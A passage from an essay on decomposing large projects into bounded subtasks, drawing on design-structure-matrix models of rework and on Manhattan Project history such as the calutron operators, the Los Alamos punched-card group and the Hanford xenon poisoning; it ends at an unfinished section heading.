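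Suppose a project consists of a pump and a motor, each of which takes one unit of work to design. Each unit of work on the motor causes 0.5 units of rework on the pump, and each unit on the pump causes 0.4 on the motor. After the first round, the designers have 0.5 units to redo on the pump and 0.4 on the motor. Doing that rework leaves 0.2 units on each part. If the coupling were 0.9 and 1.2 instead, the same two rounds would leave 1.08 units on each part, which is more than the designers started with.

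| Round | Total work with entries 0.5 and 0.4 | Total work with entries 0.9 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 2.33 |

In the first case the rounds add up to 3.625 units, so coupling has raised the work by about 80 per cent. In the second case the rework grows by 8 per cent every two rounds and never dies out. What matters is the product of the two entries, because a change has to pass through both of them to get back to where it started. If the entries are *a* and *b*, and *ab* is less than 1, the total is

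(2 + *a* + *b*) / (1 − *ab*).

Entries of 0.5 and 0.4 have a product of 0.2, while entries of 0.9 and 1.2 have a product of 1.08. One strong link is tolerable if the link back is weak. Entries of 1.2 and 0.5, for example, lead to a lot of rework, 9.25 units in all, but it ends. If the designers can remove one of the links, there is no loop, and they can avoid rework completely by doing the parts in the right order.

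For any number of parts, (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*u*₀ gives the total work on each, where *I* is the identity matrix and *u*₀ is the list of initial amounts of work. The largest eigenvalue of *A* measures how fast the rework grows or shrinks from round to round. If it is below 1, the rework dies out. For Smith and Eppinger's four coupled camera tasks, the largest eigenvalue is 0.67, and the designers end up doing between 2.4 and 3.8 times the original work on each task.

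A design may fail to converge because no product could meet its specifications or because its designers won't compromise. Smith and Eppinger suggest abandoning such a project, or changing its specifications and restructuring the problem. They add that these remedies lie outside their model, so someone still has to replan the project after the mathematics shows that it needs replanning.

They also applied the method to brake system design at General Motors, which involved over 100 design parameters, 28 of them in a single coupled block. They asked engineers how strongly each parameter affected the others, and entered 0.5 for a strong link, 0.25 for a medium one and 0.05 for a weak one. The engineers had believed that noise, pulsation and wear determined how often they had to redo the design. The calculation instead pointed to a group of parameters that determine stopping distance, chiefly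 the car's rate of deceleration and the force the driver must put on the pedal. Experienced engineers who knew their own parts well could still be wrong about which parts of the whole caused most of the rework.

### Why larger projects can oscillate

Adding parts to a project that converges slowly can stop it from converging at all, even if every link between parts is weak. Suppose each unit of work on any part causes 0.1 units of rework on every other part. With five parts, the designers do about 1.7 times the original work. With ten parts they do ten times the original work, and with eleven the rework never ends. If the designers instead split ten parts into two groups of five, and reduce the rework each part causes on parts in the other group to 0.01 units, they do only about 1.8 times the original work.

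Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier (2003), in *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*, asked whether frequent communication could control this effect of size or whether it was inevitable. In their model, teams make decisions about their own components, which together determine how well the product performs. Even when each component was simple, dependence between components produced a *rugged landscape*. If performance is pictured as height, this landscape has many separate peaks, so a team that accepts only improvements can end up on a low one. They also found conditions under which the design swings back and forth, or drifts towards solutions that perform badly.

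Teams can get into such swings without anyone making a foolish decision. Suppose two teams share a 10-kilowatt power supply, and each plans every week to use whatever the other left free in last week's report. If both reports start at zero, both teams plan to use 10 kilowatts. The next week, each sees that nothing is left and plans to use none, and the week after, both plan to use 10 again. If one team decided first and told the other at once, they would settle immediately. The remedies that Mihm and colleagues derive include immediate communication, dividing the product into modules, and sharing preliminary information.

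In a companion article, *Concurrent Engineering and Design Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*, Loch, Mihm and Huchzermeier (2003) add that designers may finish the whole design disproportionately sooner if they give up the last few per cent of performance in each component. This matters for bounded subtasks because each has its own test of success, and a test that rewards those last few per cent could slow the project even though every team passes. Whoever writes the tests therefore needs some idea of how the components affect one another.

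Huberman and Wilkinson (2005), in *Performance Variability and Project Dynamics*, account for chance in real projects by letting the entries of Smith and Eppinger's matrix vary randomly from one period to the next. In one hypothetical software project, a database component would have 60 per cent of its work left after a week if its designer worked in isolation, but changes to the other two components raise that to 97 per cent. They find that the average completion time rises with the size of the project. Finishing times cluster around that average when the fluctuations are small, but past a certain threshold a few projects take far longer than the rest. A modular structure helps with both slow convergence and random fluctuations, because the fluctuations do most harm in projects that already converge slowly.

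These mathematical results apply to real engineering only as far as the models match it, and there is some evidence that they do. *Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity* (Schlick and Demissie, 2011) cites studies of car development in which projects swung irregularly between being ahead of and behind schedule. One product manager told researchers, "We just churn and chase our tails", until someone admits that the launch date is out of reach. Hiding bad news can make this worse. *A Complex Systems Perspective on Concurrent Engineering*, a page from the New England Complex Systems Institute, summarises a model in which schedules and quality suffer disproportionately when workers conceal necessary changes from other teams. AI workers might have less reason to hide such changes, but they would still have to recognise when a change in their own part affected someone else's.

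### Organisations that mirror their products

If coupled parts need frequent communication, a sensible company will put the people who design them close together. Car makers do this. Schlick and Demissie describe projects with hundreds of engineers in dozens of teams, usually one for each subsystem, such as the body, powertrain or chassis, with further teams to coordinate them and integrate the results. The *mirroring hypothesis* is the idea that the ties within an organisation will match the technical dependencies in what it makes.

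In *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2010), Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed 102 empirical studies relevant to the hypothesis, which predicts that people who build tightly coupled products will have close organisational ties. It held in 69 per cent of the cases. (A version published in 2016 covers 142 studies.) Support was strongest within single firms, weaker across firms, and relatively weak in open collaborative projects such as open-source software. The exceptions show that people can build tightly coupled products without these ties. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to *actionable transparency*, which means that everyone can see the whole design as it changes and can act on what they see. Contributors can then coordinate through the design itself.

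The exceptions may be more relevant than the rule for AI services. Many AI systems could read the same files and respond to each other's changes within seconds, much as open-source programmers do when they work without a matching organisation. But this works by letting contributors see beyond their own part. A system that searches the whole design for conflicts with its own component needs a view of the whole. Transparency may therefore replace a central planner but make the individual tasks less bounded.

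The 69 per cent is weaker evidence about how people work out where to divide a project. A company may organise itself around a good architecture its engineers have worked out, or it may design a product in three parts because it already had three departments. The organisation and the product will match in both cases, and it is hard to establish which came first from a study that looks at them only afterwards.

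### Where the division comes from

Simon's story begins after Hora has designed a watch that can be built from stable subassemblies of ten parts. Smith and Eppinger similarly assume that the tasks and the links between them are known and don't change during the project. Once the links are known, much of the remaining work is mechanical. There are about 6 × 10²¹ ways to sort 28 brake parameters into groups, far too many to try them all, but a program can search for a good grouping or order without information about what a brake is for. Finding a division could therefore be a bounded subtask itself, provided somebody can supply the matrix of links.

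At General Motors, the engineers generally didn't understand the interactions across the whole brake system well, and no single engineer supplied the matrix. The researchers put it together from interviews, internal documents and an earlier study of the same brakes. This is a small piece of evidence that people can map a project without anyone who already understands all of it. The researchers still had to build a view of the whole, even if it was only a table of strong, medium and weak links.

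They could also draw on the engineers' long experience of designing brakes, a mature technology. Smith and Eppinger acknowledge that their assumption of known, stable links is less true of a completely new technology. The atomic bomb was such a technology in 1942, so there were no experienced designers to interview.

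## The Manhattan Project: work done without knowing its purpose

The US Army set up the Manhattan District, its organisation for building the bomb, in June 1942. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Nichols, who later ran the district, recalls that President Roosevelt had received a report that the scientists were ready to build plants. The Army soon found that nothing was ready. Nichols was looking for a site in Tennessee by early July, and Groves took charge in September.

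The first staff reached Los Alamos in March 1943, the same month builders finished the first building at Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants for enriching uranium. The Los Alamos laboratory tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and an American aircraft dropped another on Hiroshima on 6 August. President Truman, announcing the attack, said the project had cost two billion dollars. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025) puts the cost of Y-12 at $427 million, about a fifth of that total.

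Groves compartmentalized the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, supervisors told workers only what they needed to know, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. He was almost as guarded with his superiors. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, he said of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, "I would not have told him anything about what really counted". In another, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, he said he had signed so few documents because "if you put it on paper it became a security hazard".

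The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because someone has to judge in advance what a worker needs to know. That is easy when the person who designed the job understands it completely, but much harder when the job carries a risk they haven't thought of.

### The dials at Y-12

Y-12 separated uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, from the uranium-238 that makes up more than 99 per cent of natural uranium. Theodore Rockwell, an engineer on the project, describes the process in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* (2007). Heaters turned a uranium compound into vapour inside a D-shaped tank called a calutron, and a filament gave the atoms an electric charge. A huge magnet bent their paths into a semicircle. The heavier atoms followed a slightly wider curve, so the two isotopes landed in different receivers, although many atoms went astray.

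Each operator sat at a control panel and turned certain knobs until the meters showed a set reading. The right reading would have changed as the plant fed in richer uranium. George Banic, who worked on the calutrons, recalls in Y-12's *Both construction and operations continue to increase* that staff therefore fitted shunts, which divert part of the current around a meter, so operators could always aim for the same number. They never had to know how pure the uranium was. Each panel had its own operator at first, but soon one operator could look after as many as four.

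The calutron operator's job was very close to a bounded subtask. The operator kept a reading on a panel at a set number and called a supervisor if the needle wouldn't settle, and nothing in the task referred to a bomb. But people who understood the machine had to make the job that simple. At Berkeley, where the physicist Ernest Lawrence had developed the calutron, only people with advanced degrees had run one. Lawrence's team operated each new unit at Oak Ridge until they had learned how to run it, then handed it to the contractor, Tennessee Eastman, whose trainees were mostly young women just out of high school.

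The National Park Service says that administrators gave these 10,000 women no clue to what they were making. Nichols remembered cover stories, including one that the plant made a catalyst for aircraft fuel. Gladys Owens, an operator, remembered 60 years later that a man had told her training class he could only tell them how to do the work, and God help them if the enemy got it first. People with more technical jobs knew more. In the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, a Y-12 chemist recalls that he worked with uranium but could refer to it only by a codename, under threat of imprisonment.

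### Did the operators outproduce the scientists?

The best-known story about the operators comes from Nichols. He told Lawrence that they were producing more than Lawrence's PhDs, and when the two men checked, it was true. Lawrence said his people weren't trying. Nichols told him to make them try, and the operators won the resulting contest. Nichols thought they won because they had trained "like soldiers", while the scientists couldn't resist investigating every small movement of the dials.

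This story is plausible but anecdotal. Nichols was responsible for the plant and could see its production figures, but neither his account nor the later versions give any. The Department of Energy presents the story as fact. The Tennessee Encyclopedia places the losing team at Berkeley, although Nichols describes Lawrence's people working on units at Oak Ridge. The original comparison was also unfair to the scientists, because they were still learning how each unit worked while they ran it. The contest may have been fairer, but Nichols doesn't say whether the two sides had similar machines.

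In Rockwell's anecdote, a PhD would sometimes stop at a panel and try to tune it a little better, and the output would fall until the operator took over again. He thought the women had a feel for the machine, like a country boy who can tune an old car without knowing any engineering. Nichols thought they won by following instructions, whereas Rockwell's account suggests they had learned something nobody had taught them. If Rockwell is right, the job was less bounded than it looked, because written instructions alone would not have been enough. Neither man thought that knowing about isotopes or the bomb helped the operators keep the needle steady.

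### The punched-card group

The "computers" at Los Alamos were people with mechanical calculators. Their supervisor, Mary Frankel, broke each problem into steps on a printed form. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, gives the example of finding the midpoint of two numbers. Two rows of the form showed where to find the numbers, a third was for adding them, and a fourth for dividing the sum by two. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, reports that the group did its more important calculations twice and that a supervisor checked results along the way.

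In March 1944 the physicists used this group of human computers to test a procedure for IBM punched-card machines that hadn't arrived yet. Each person did only one operation, such as multiplying, adding or cubing, and passed the result along on an index card. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk about his wartime experiences, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that this was far faster than having each person do every step. When the machines came, the group kept pace with them for two days before the people tired.

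The laboratory then used the machines to simulate implosion, in which explosives crush the core of a bomb. Most of the operators were soldiers whom the Army had picked for their technical ability. According to Feynman, nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they finished only three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work to them. The operators began to invent better methods and work at night without supervision, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

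By Feynman's figures, the group became nine times as fast, but the laboratory's historians give figures that work out to a little more than a threefold increase. Lewis counts eight problems finished by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived, and Archer counts 12 from April to July 1945. The later rate, three a month, matches Feynman's, but the earlier rate was nearly one a month, compared with Feynman's one every three months.

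Other things had changed as well. In November 1944 the group began using new multiplying machines, specially built by IBM, which removed several manual steps. Two of them could also divide, which the operators had previously done by matching cards against a table of reciprocals. In January 1945 Feynman took over from Stanley Frankel, who by Feynman's account had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone. The operators, none of whom had used punched-card machines before coming to Los Alamos, had also gained months of practice.

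Archer thinks Feynman's briefing probably took place in April 1945, after a month in which the group finished nothing. If so, the new multipliers alone cannot explain the improvement, because they had already been in use for about five months. But the date is an estimate, so this argument is not very strong.

Archer attributes much of the improvement to a change in method. The operators started running two or three problems at once, each on cards of a different colour, so that machines no longer stood idle while a single deck moved from one to the next. Lewis says the operators devised this after the briefing, so it may be one of the briefing's effects rather than a separate cause of the improvement.

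Feynman describes another of their inventions. Just before the bomb test, the group had about a month to finish a calculation, too little time to start again whenever a machine made a mistake. The operators noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, then a few more in the cycle after that. So they took about ten cards from around the mistake and ran them as a separate deck. This small deck went through the machines faster than the main deck of 50, and when it caught up, they used it to replace the spoiled cards.

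To think of this, the operators had to understand how the numbers depended on one another, but they didn't have to know that the numbers described a bomb. Feynman's lecture explained both and also gave them a reason to work through the night, so we can't tell from his story which of these mattered most. The hand-computing group received no such lecture and kept working throughout the war, but it is only a rough comparison, because several members were married to scientists on the project and may have known more than was written on their forms.

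### Enriched uranium and water

At Oak Ridge, ignorance could have killed people. Uranium goes *critical* when the neutrons from each splitting atom cause, on average, at least one more atom to split, so the reaction sustains itself. The amount of uranium-235 this takes depends on its concentration, its shape and what surrounds it. Water can greatly reduce that amount because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily.

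The fullest account is Feynman's own, told many years later as a funny story with himself as the hero. The printed talk isn't reliable on numbers (it gives the decimal expansion of 1/243 as that of 1/273). The National Park Service says only that he went to Oak Ridge briefly to help with safety measures. The details below are therefore anecdotal, although the physics is sound.

The Oak Ridge staff kept making mistakes in measuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, even after Los Alamos sent them instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing, and the Army objected before letting him visit. While walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling along a large bottle of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would.

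Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material. They did not know that a far smaller amount in water, perhaps a hundredth by Feynman's recollection, could start a reaction that would kill people nearby. The physicists at Los Alamos knew this, but they did not know how the plant stored and moved its uranium. Recognizing the danger required both sets of facts, which compartmentalization kept apart. Segrè discovered it by accident while visiting for another reason.

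Oppenheimer asked Segrè to go through the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, one for solutions and the other for dry powder. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but missed others on the far side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so two storerooms that looked safe separately could be dangerous together.

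The remedies were simply to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the plant's solutions and to keep the boxes further apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining them. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow such rules without understanding the reasons, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told them. The colonel agreed. Feynman then told the staff how neutrons behave, why slow ones are more effective and what cadmium does. The explanation he describes did not include the bomb's design.

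The calutron operators had no trouble following rules they didn't understand, so Feynman's claim needs some defence. Each operator had a meter showing the quantity that mattered. The people storing uranium had no similar way to see how close they were to criticality, which could change if someone used a wider vat or stacked boxes in the next room. Anyone writing rules for them would have had to foresee all of these changes. Barnett and Gillen raise this difficulty about writing a manual for a project whose parts affect one another.

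After the explanation, the staff set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant. On a later visit Feynman couldn't read their blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, hoping they would correct him if it wasn't a valve. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and found that he had pointed to a real fault. The story may have been embellished, but in it the engineers work out the consequences for themselves, which they could hardly have done before they were told about neutrons.

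### Open discussion inside Los Alamos

Oppenheimer insisted that Los Alamos hold a weekly scientific colloquium and allow other exchanges between its scientists because he thought these were essential for solving hard problems. Groves accepted this as an exception, provided the discussions stayed inside the laboratory's fence.

An outsider to a problem may know something useful about it, and it is hard to predict who will. Lewis and Archer describe an example from the Governing Board, a smaller weekly meeting of the laboratory's leaders. In autumn 1943 the human computers were struggling with calculations for the bomb. Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, raised the problem with the board, and Dana Mitchell, who was in charge of buying equipment, suggested IBM machines. Mitchell had seen an astronomer use them at Columbia University. Under a strict need-to-know rule, a purchasing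 officer would have had no reason to hear about neutron calculations.

Feynman tells a similar story about Chicago, where he went from group to group asking each to explain its problem. One group had worked on a problem for three months and solved it in half an hour after he suggested a different approach. This too is an anecdote, and people remember such visits better than ones where the visitor didn't help.

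Groves had good reason to worry about open discussion. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. But secrecy also caused practical problems. Los Alamos couldn't tell IBM where its machines were going, so IBM couldn't send anyone to install them. Feynman and two colleagues had to assemble them from wiring diagrams, until a former IBM technician whom the Army had drafted arrived to finish the job.

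In Simon's terms, the fence between Los Alamos and the plants was a boundary between parts of a nearly decomposable system. It did little harm where each side needed only summary information from the other, such as the amount of uranium the bomb would need. It failed where they depended on each other more closely than Groves's organisation assumed, as in the measurement and storage of enriched uranium.

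### Who needed to know the aim

The calutron operators and human computers did work that was bounded in practice. Their supervisors could check it against a meter reading or a second calculation, and someone who understood more was available to handle anything unusual. Given the size of the plants, jobs that didn't require knowing the project's aim probably made up most of its labour.

The plant staff at Oak Ridge needed to know more about the physics of the material they handled, but in principle someone could have taught them to avoid criticality without mentioning a weapon. The punched-card operators are a less clear case. They could run the machines without knowing what the numbers meant, but they improved the method only when they went beyond their instructions, and knowing the aim at least gave them a reason to try.

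The scientists choosing a design needed to know the project's aim. Lewis reports that the simulations cast doubt on an early design with a hollow plutonium core, because uneven compression might have stopped it from coming together properly. A solid core, which the physicist Robert Christy had proposed, looked more promising. A punched-card operator could correctly produce the figures for both cores without knowing their purpose, but the laboratory's leaders had to judge which core was more likely to give them a working bomb in time.

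## The Manhattan Project: changing the plan when an assumption failed

On 5 October 1942, soon after he took charge, Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of uranium or plutonium a bomb would need. He expected a margin of error of about 25 or 50 per cent, but they said they were confident only to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). An earlier construction schedule had proved useless because nobody knew enough to begin even a general design.

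A project that starts from such guesses will have to change its plan. That requires noticing that an assumption is false, working out what this means for the other parts, and having the authority to move people and money. Noticing the failure might be a bounded subtask even if the rest is not. In 1944 important assumptions failed at Los Alamos, Hanford and Oak Ridge, and each place needed a different kind of response.

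### Why plutonium ruled out the gun

Thin Man, the first design for a plutonium bomb, was a gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another. The pieces could sustain a chain reaction only when brought together. A stray neutron could start the reaction while they were still closing. This *predetonation* would make the bomb fizzle, because the pieces would melt or fly apart before much of the plutonium had split. By March 1944 engineers had a model of Thin Man ready for tests with B-29 bombers, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office.

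The designers knew about predetonation from the start. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of any light elements mixed with it, so the laboratory's chemists were trying to make the plutonium very pure. The limit for three of these elements was less than one part per million, according to *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official Los Alamos history.

Some atoms also release neutrons by splitting on their own, which is called *spontaneous fission*. Plutonium-239, the isotope the project wanted, rarely does this. A reactor makes it from uranium-238 atoms that have each absorbed a neutron, but plutonium-239 left in the reactor can absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often. The laboratory's early samples came from a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and had been exposed to far fewer neutrons. Segrè received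 the first sample from the Oak Ridge reactor on 5 April 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. Its spontaneous fission rate was five times that of the cyclotron samples, and plutonium from the more powerful Hanford reactors would have an even higher rate.

If stray neutrons appear at random at an average rate *r*, and the pieces take time *t* to come together, the chance that none appears in that time is e⁻ʳᵗ. Suppose an average of 0.1 stray neutrons appear per firing of a gun, and any one would spoil the shot. The gun then works 90 per cent of the time. With five times as many neutrons it works 61 per cent of the time, and with 25 times as many, 8 per cent.

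A gun five times as fast would have made up for five times as many neutrons, but the plutonium gun's 3,000 feet per second was already near the limit for standard designs. The weight of a gun also rises with the square of its speed, so the faster gun would have weighed 25 times as much. More purification couldn't help, because the two plutonium isotopes are chemically almost identical.

### From a measurement to a decision

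The work of Segrè's group was close to a bounded subtask, because the group had a sample to measure and a number to report, and could check the number by repeating the measurement. But someone first had to decide that the number was worth measuring. *Technical Review to August 1944* attributes the laboratory's interest in the measurement partly to a report from France that polonium gave off unexplained neutrons. The Governing Board's members doubted the report but noted in their minutes that the laboratory should look into spontaneous neutron emission generally. Separately, measurements for a proposed uranium hydride bomb, later abandoned, led theorists to expect some plutonium-240 in reactor plutonium.

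The chemist Glenn Seaborg had also warned of this, according to Atomic Archive's *Elimination of Thin Man*. Bernstein (2007) points out in *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission* that the surprise was how much plutonium-240 the reactor had made.

To conclude that the design had failed, somebody had to combine the fission rate with the top speed of a gun, the conditions inside the Hanford reactors, the time needed to build a plant to separate the isotopes, and the progress of implosion, then the alternative design. Different groups held these facts, some of them at other sites. The laboratory kept checking the measurement until July. Its leaders then judged that an isotope plant could hardly be ready in time, which left implosion, although the evidence for it so far was not encouraging.

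They stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July. The next day Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that the measurements were new and that the laboratory might have misinterpreted them. In the letter, which Lenfle quotes, he proposed to begin closing the purification programme at once but to keep the essential staff and equipment for a month, so that the laboratory could resume the work at any time in that period and lose no more than a month. A rule written in advance might have set the fission rate at which to abandon the gun, but it is harder to imagine one that also specified how cautiously to abandon it.

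By then the chemists had nearly reached their original purity targets. The project no longer needed such pure plutonium, because implosion brings the material together so much faster that it tolerates more stray neutrons. The chemists could not have learned this by measuring their progress against those targets, so somebody who knew what the plutonium was for had to relax the standard.

### Reorganising Los Alamos around implosion

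Los Alamos had been organised around making gun-type bombs. Lenfle reports that Oppenheimer redeployed its resources in two weeks. Atomic Archive's *Reorganizing for the Final Push* dates his order to July. The official account, Hawkins's *Manhattan District History* (1961), places the reorganisation in August and describes which groups moved.

| Division | Leader | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| G (Weapon Physics) | Robert Bacher | New, with groups from Experimental Physics and Ordnance Engineering |
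| X (Explosives) | George Kistiakowsky | New, with groups from Ordnance Engineering |
| R (Research) | Robert Wilson | New name for Experimental Physics, without the groups that went to G |
| O (Ordnance) | William Parsons | Kept the groups that did not go to G or X |
| F | Enrico Fermi | New in September, with groups studying a small reactor and the hydrogen bomb |
| T (Theoretical) | Hans Bethe | Same structure, but several groups had new work |

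The Chemistry and Metallurgy Division also kept its structure while some of its work changed. Work on the uranium gun, which had turned out to be fairly simple, continued as before.

The new divisions depended heavily on one another. G and X worked on different aspects of the same implosion and shared equipment and sometimes staff. O Division had to ask both before simplifying a part for manufacture. T Division assigned theorists to particular experimental groups, whose meetings they attended. Implosion seems to have had many more of Smith and Eppinger's feedback loops than the gun, and its teams had less to work with. Gillier and Lenfle's *Experimenting in the Unknown* finds that the teams lacked theory, adequate instruments and an established organisation.

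The committees changed too. In July Oppenheimer had divided the overburdened Governing Board into an Administrative Board and a Technical Board. As the schedule tightened, the Technical Board couldn't cope either and stopped meeting. More specialised committees took over, including one for detonators and one for combat delivery. In March 1945 the Cowpuncher Committee began meeting to "ride herd on" the implosion programme. It met often and published a report twice a month on the state of the experiments, the workshops and the purchasing. Even after the laboratory settled on a design that spring, a group at the California Institute of Technology continued a standby implosion programme.

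Giving up Thin Man was one decision, but the laboratory kept replanning the implosion work for most of the following year.

### The reactor that shut itself down

Hanford's first large reactor, the B reactor, started up in September 1944, ran for a while and then shut down on its own. Some hours later it restarted, then stopped again. The cause was xenon-135. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons so strongly that too few remained to keep the reaction going. With the reactor off, the xenon gradually decayed into an isotope that absorbs few neutrons, and the reaction could start again.

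Physicists use a unit called the *barn* to measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. In the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, a chemist from DuPont, which built and ran Hanford, recalls that the highest value then known was about 50,000 barns. The physicist John Wheeler had calculated that a fission product would cause serious trouble only above about 150,000 barns. Xenon-135's value turned out to be about 3.5 million.

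Wheeler and Babcock had visited the smaller reactor at Oak Ridge beforehand to look for such a poison, but its operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to tell whether it was losing neutrons in the way Wheeler feared. Babcock thought he had enough authority to insist on better measurements, but he also needed the operators' goodwill, so he let the matter drop. Decades later he still didn't know whether that was right. The two men knew what to look for, but to find it they would have had to get the operators to change how they worked.

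After the shutdown, Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's technical director for the project, plotted the readings and recognised radioactive decay, according to Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*. In Web of Stories' *More detailed account of the Hanford problems*, Wheeler says he inferred that a harmless "mother" atom was turning into a poisonous "daughter", each with a lifetime of several hours. On a chart of nuclei, he found that only iodine and xenon fitted. Babcock remembered three candidate pairs, with a team to calculate how the reactor would behave if each were the cause. Wheeler says the analysis took one day and that even Fermi, a habitual sceptic, accepted it.

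Much of this diagnosis was bounded work. In Babcock's account, each team had a pair of atoms to investigate and could test its answer by comparing its curve with the readings. Choosing the candidates took a very good physicist, but Wheeler could do it without thinking about the bomb.

The remedy was to load more fuel. The original design had 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004. Weinberg (2004) explains in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that he and Eugene Wigner had to design for only 200 tons of uranium because it was very scarce in early 1942. More was available by the time DuPont joined. A member of the Chicago design group told a Nuclear Museum interviewer that the 1,500 tubes formed a roughly circular pattern and the extra 504 filled in the corners.

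Participants disagree about who deserves credit for the larger number of tubes. Weinberg had heard that Fermi first suggested it and that George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, made the decision. A correspondent in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* credits Hood Worthington, also of DuPont, with applying a one-third margin normal in chemical engineering. Graves told the Nuclear Museum that the story of the tubes had acquired some mythology.

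Babcock gives the most detailed account. One Saturday afternoon he and Graves met two of DuPont's manufacturing managers, and Babcock spent about twenty minutes arguing for the extra tubes. He pointed out that the reactor had very few neutrons to spare, and that small changes, such as slightly larger aluminium tubes and extra holes for instruments, kept using them up. He didn't predict xenon poisoning. The steelwork that the tubes had to pass through was nearly ready to leave the factory, and changing it after that would have been impractical. The managers learned that the alteration would take about a week, and agreed to it.

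The correspondent in Physics Today suggests that a reactor without enough spare capacity might have been inoperable, and that the United States would then probably have had to invade Japan. Babcock, however, thought that a reactor with 1,500 tubes would at first have produced at most about 100 grams of plutonium a day, instead of the planned 250. On his figures, the extra tubes saved a great deal of time, but the reactor would still have produced plutonium without them.

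Somebody had to accept a week's delay in return for protection against unknown problems. That judgement depended on the reactor's purpose and how far its performance might fall short. Nobody at DuPont had to foresee the xenon, redesign the reactor or reorganise the plant. The operators discharged the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

### From parallel routes to one production line

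The project gained similar protection on a far larger scale by developing several methods for the same purpose. In the spring of 1942 the chemist James Conant wrote to Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, about five methods of making material for a bomb. All looked equally promising, and Conant warned that if they discarded some, they might unknowingly be left with a slower one. Groves likewise said that if one method was good and another promising, they should build both, because time was more important than money.

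If each of *n* methods independently has a probability *p* of working in time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 50 per cent, two methods give a 75 per cent chance, three give 88 per cent, four give 94 per cent and five give 97 per cent. Lenfle reports that RAND Corporation economists who studied military research in the 1950s similarly concluded that the benefit of further attempts falls rapidly after three or four.

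This approach suits bounded work because each team can develop its own method without knowing about the others, and the people in charge can wait for results instead of predicting them. But the formula assumes that the methods fail independently, and by mid-1944 every route was in trouble. Los Alamos had a gun that should work with uranium but not enough enriched uranium to use in it, and it had no workable bomb design for the plutonium it would soon receive.

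The project overcame its difficulty with uranium by combining enrichment methods it had treated as rivals. It had rejected thermal diffusion, which uses a difference in temperature to separate the isotopes, but Philip Abelson was still developing it for the Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion could slightly enrich uranium for another plant to enrich further. Groves appointed a committee to examine the idea, then gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. The resulting plant, S-50, used the power station of K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant.

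Even slight enrichment helps because a calutron can process only a limited amount of uranium in a day. If the share of uranium-235 in its feed rises from 0.72 to 0.9 per cent, it can collect about 25 per cent more uranium-235 in the same time. In February 1945 the production committee at Oak Ridge predicted that it would be best to send the uranium through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12, and K-25's performance confirmed this in April.

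The engineers could connect the plants because each one took in uranium and put out richer uranium, and almost nothing else passed between them. Three plants can run in only six orders, so once the committee had figures for each plant, finding the best order was nearly a bounded subtask. Proposing the combination was not a bounded subtask. The staff of each plant could improve their own method, but the suggestion to combine the plants came from the director of the laboratory that was waiting for the uranium.

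Lenfle and Loch, in *Lost Roots*, use the project to criticise standard project management, in which managers define the mission and the system at the start and then work through phases with a review at each gate. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes, they say that the Manhattan Project "fundamentally violated" this approach by combining parallel trials with trial and error. Experienced managers at their seminars reacted with distaste when they heard this. The history supports Lenfle and Loch. The project's goal hardly changed, but nobody in 1942 was planning to run three enrichment plants in series or to rely on implosion alone for the plutonium bomb.

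*When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) contrasts the Manhattan Project with the Polaris missile programme, which concentrated on controlling the design process.

### Who could change the plan

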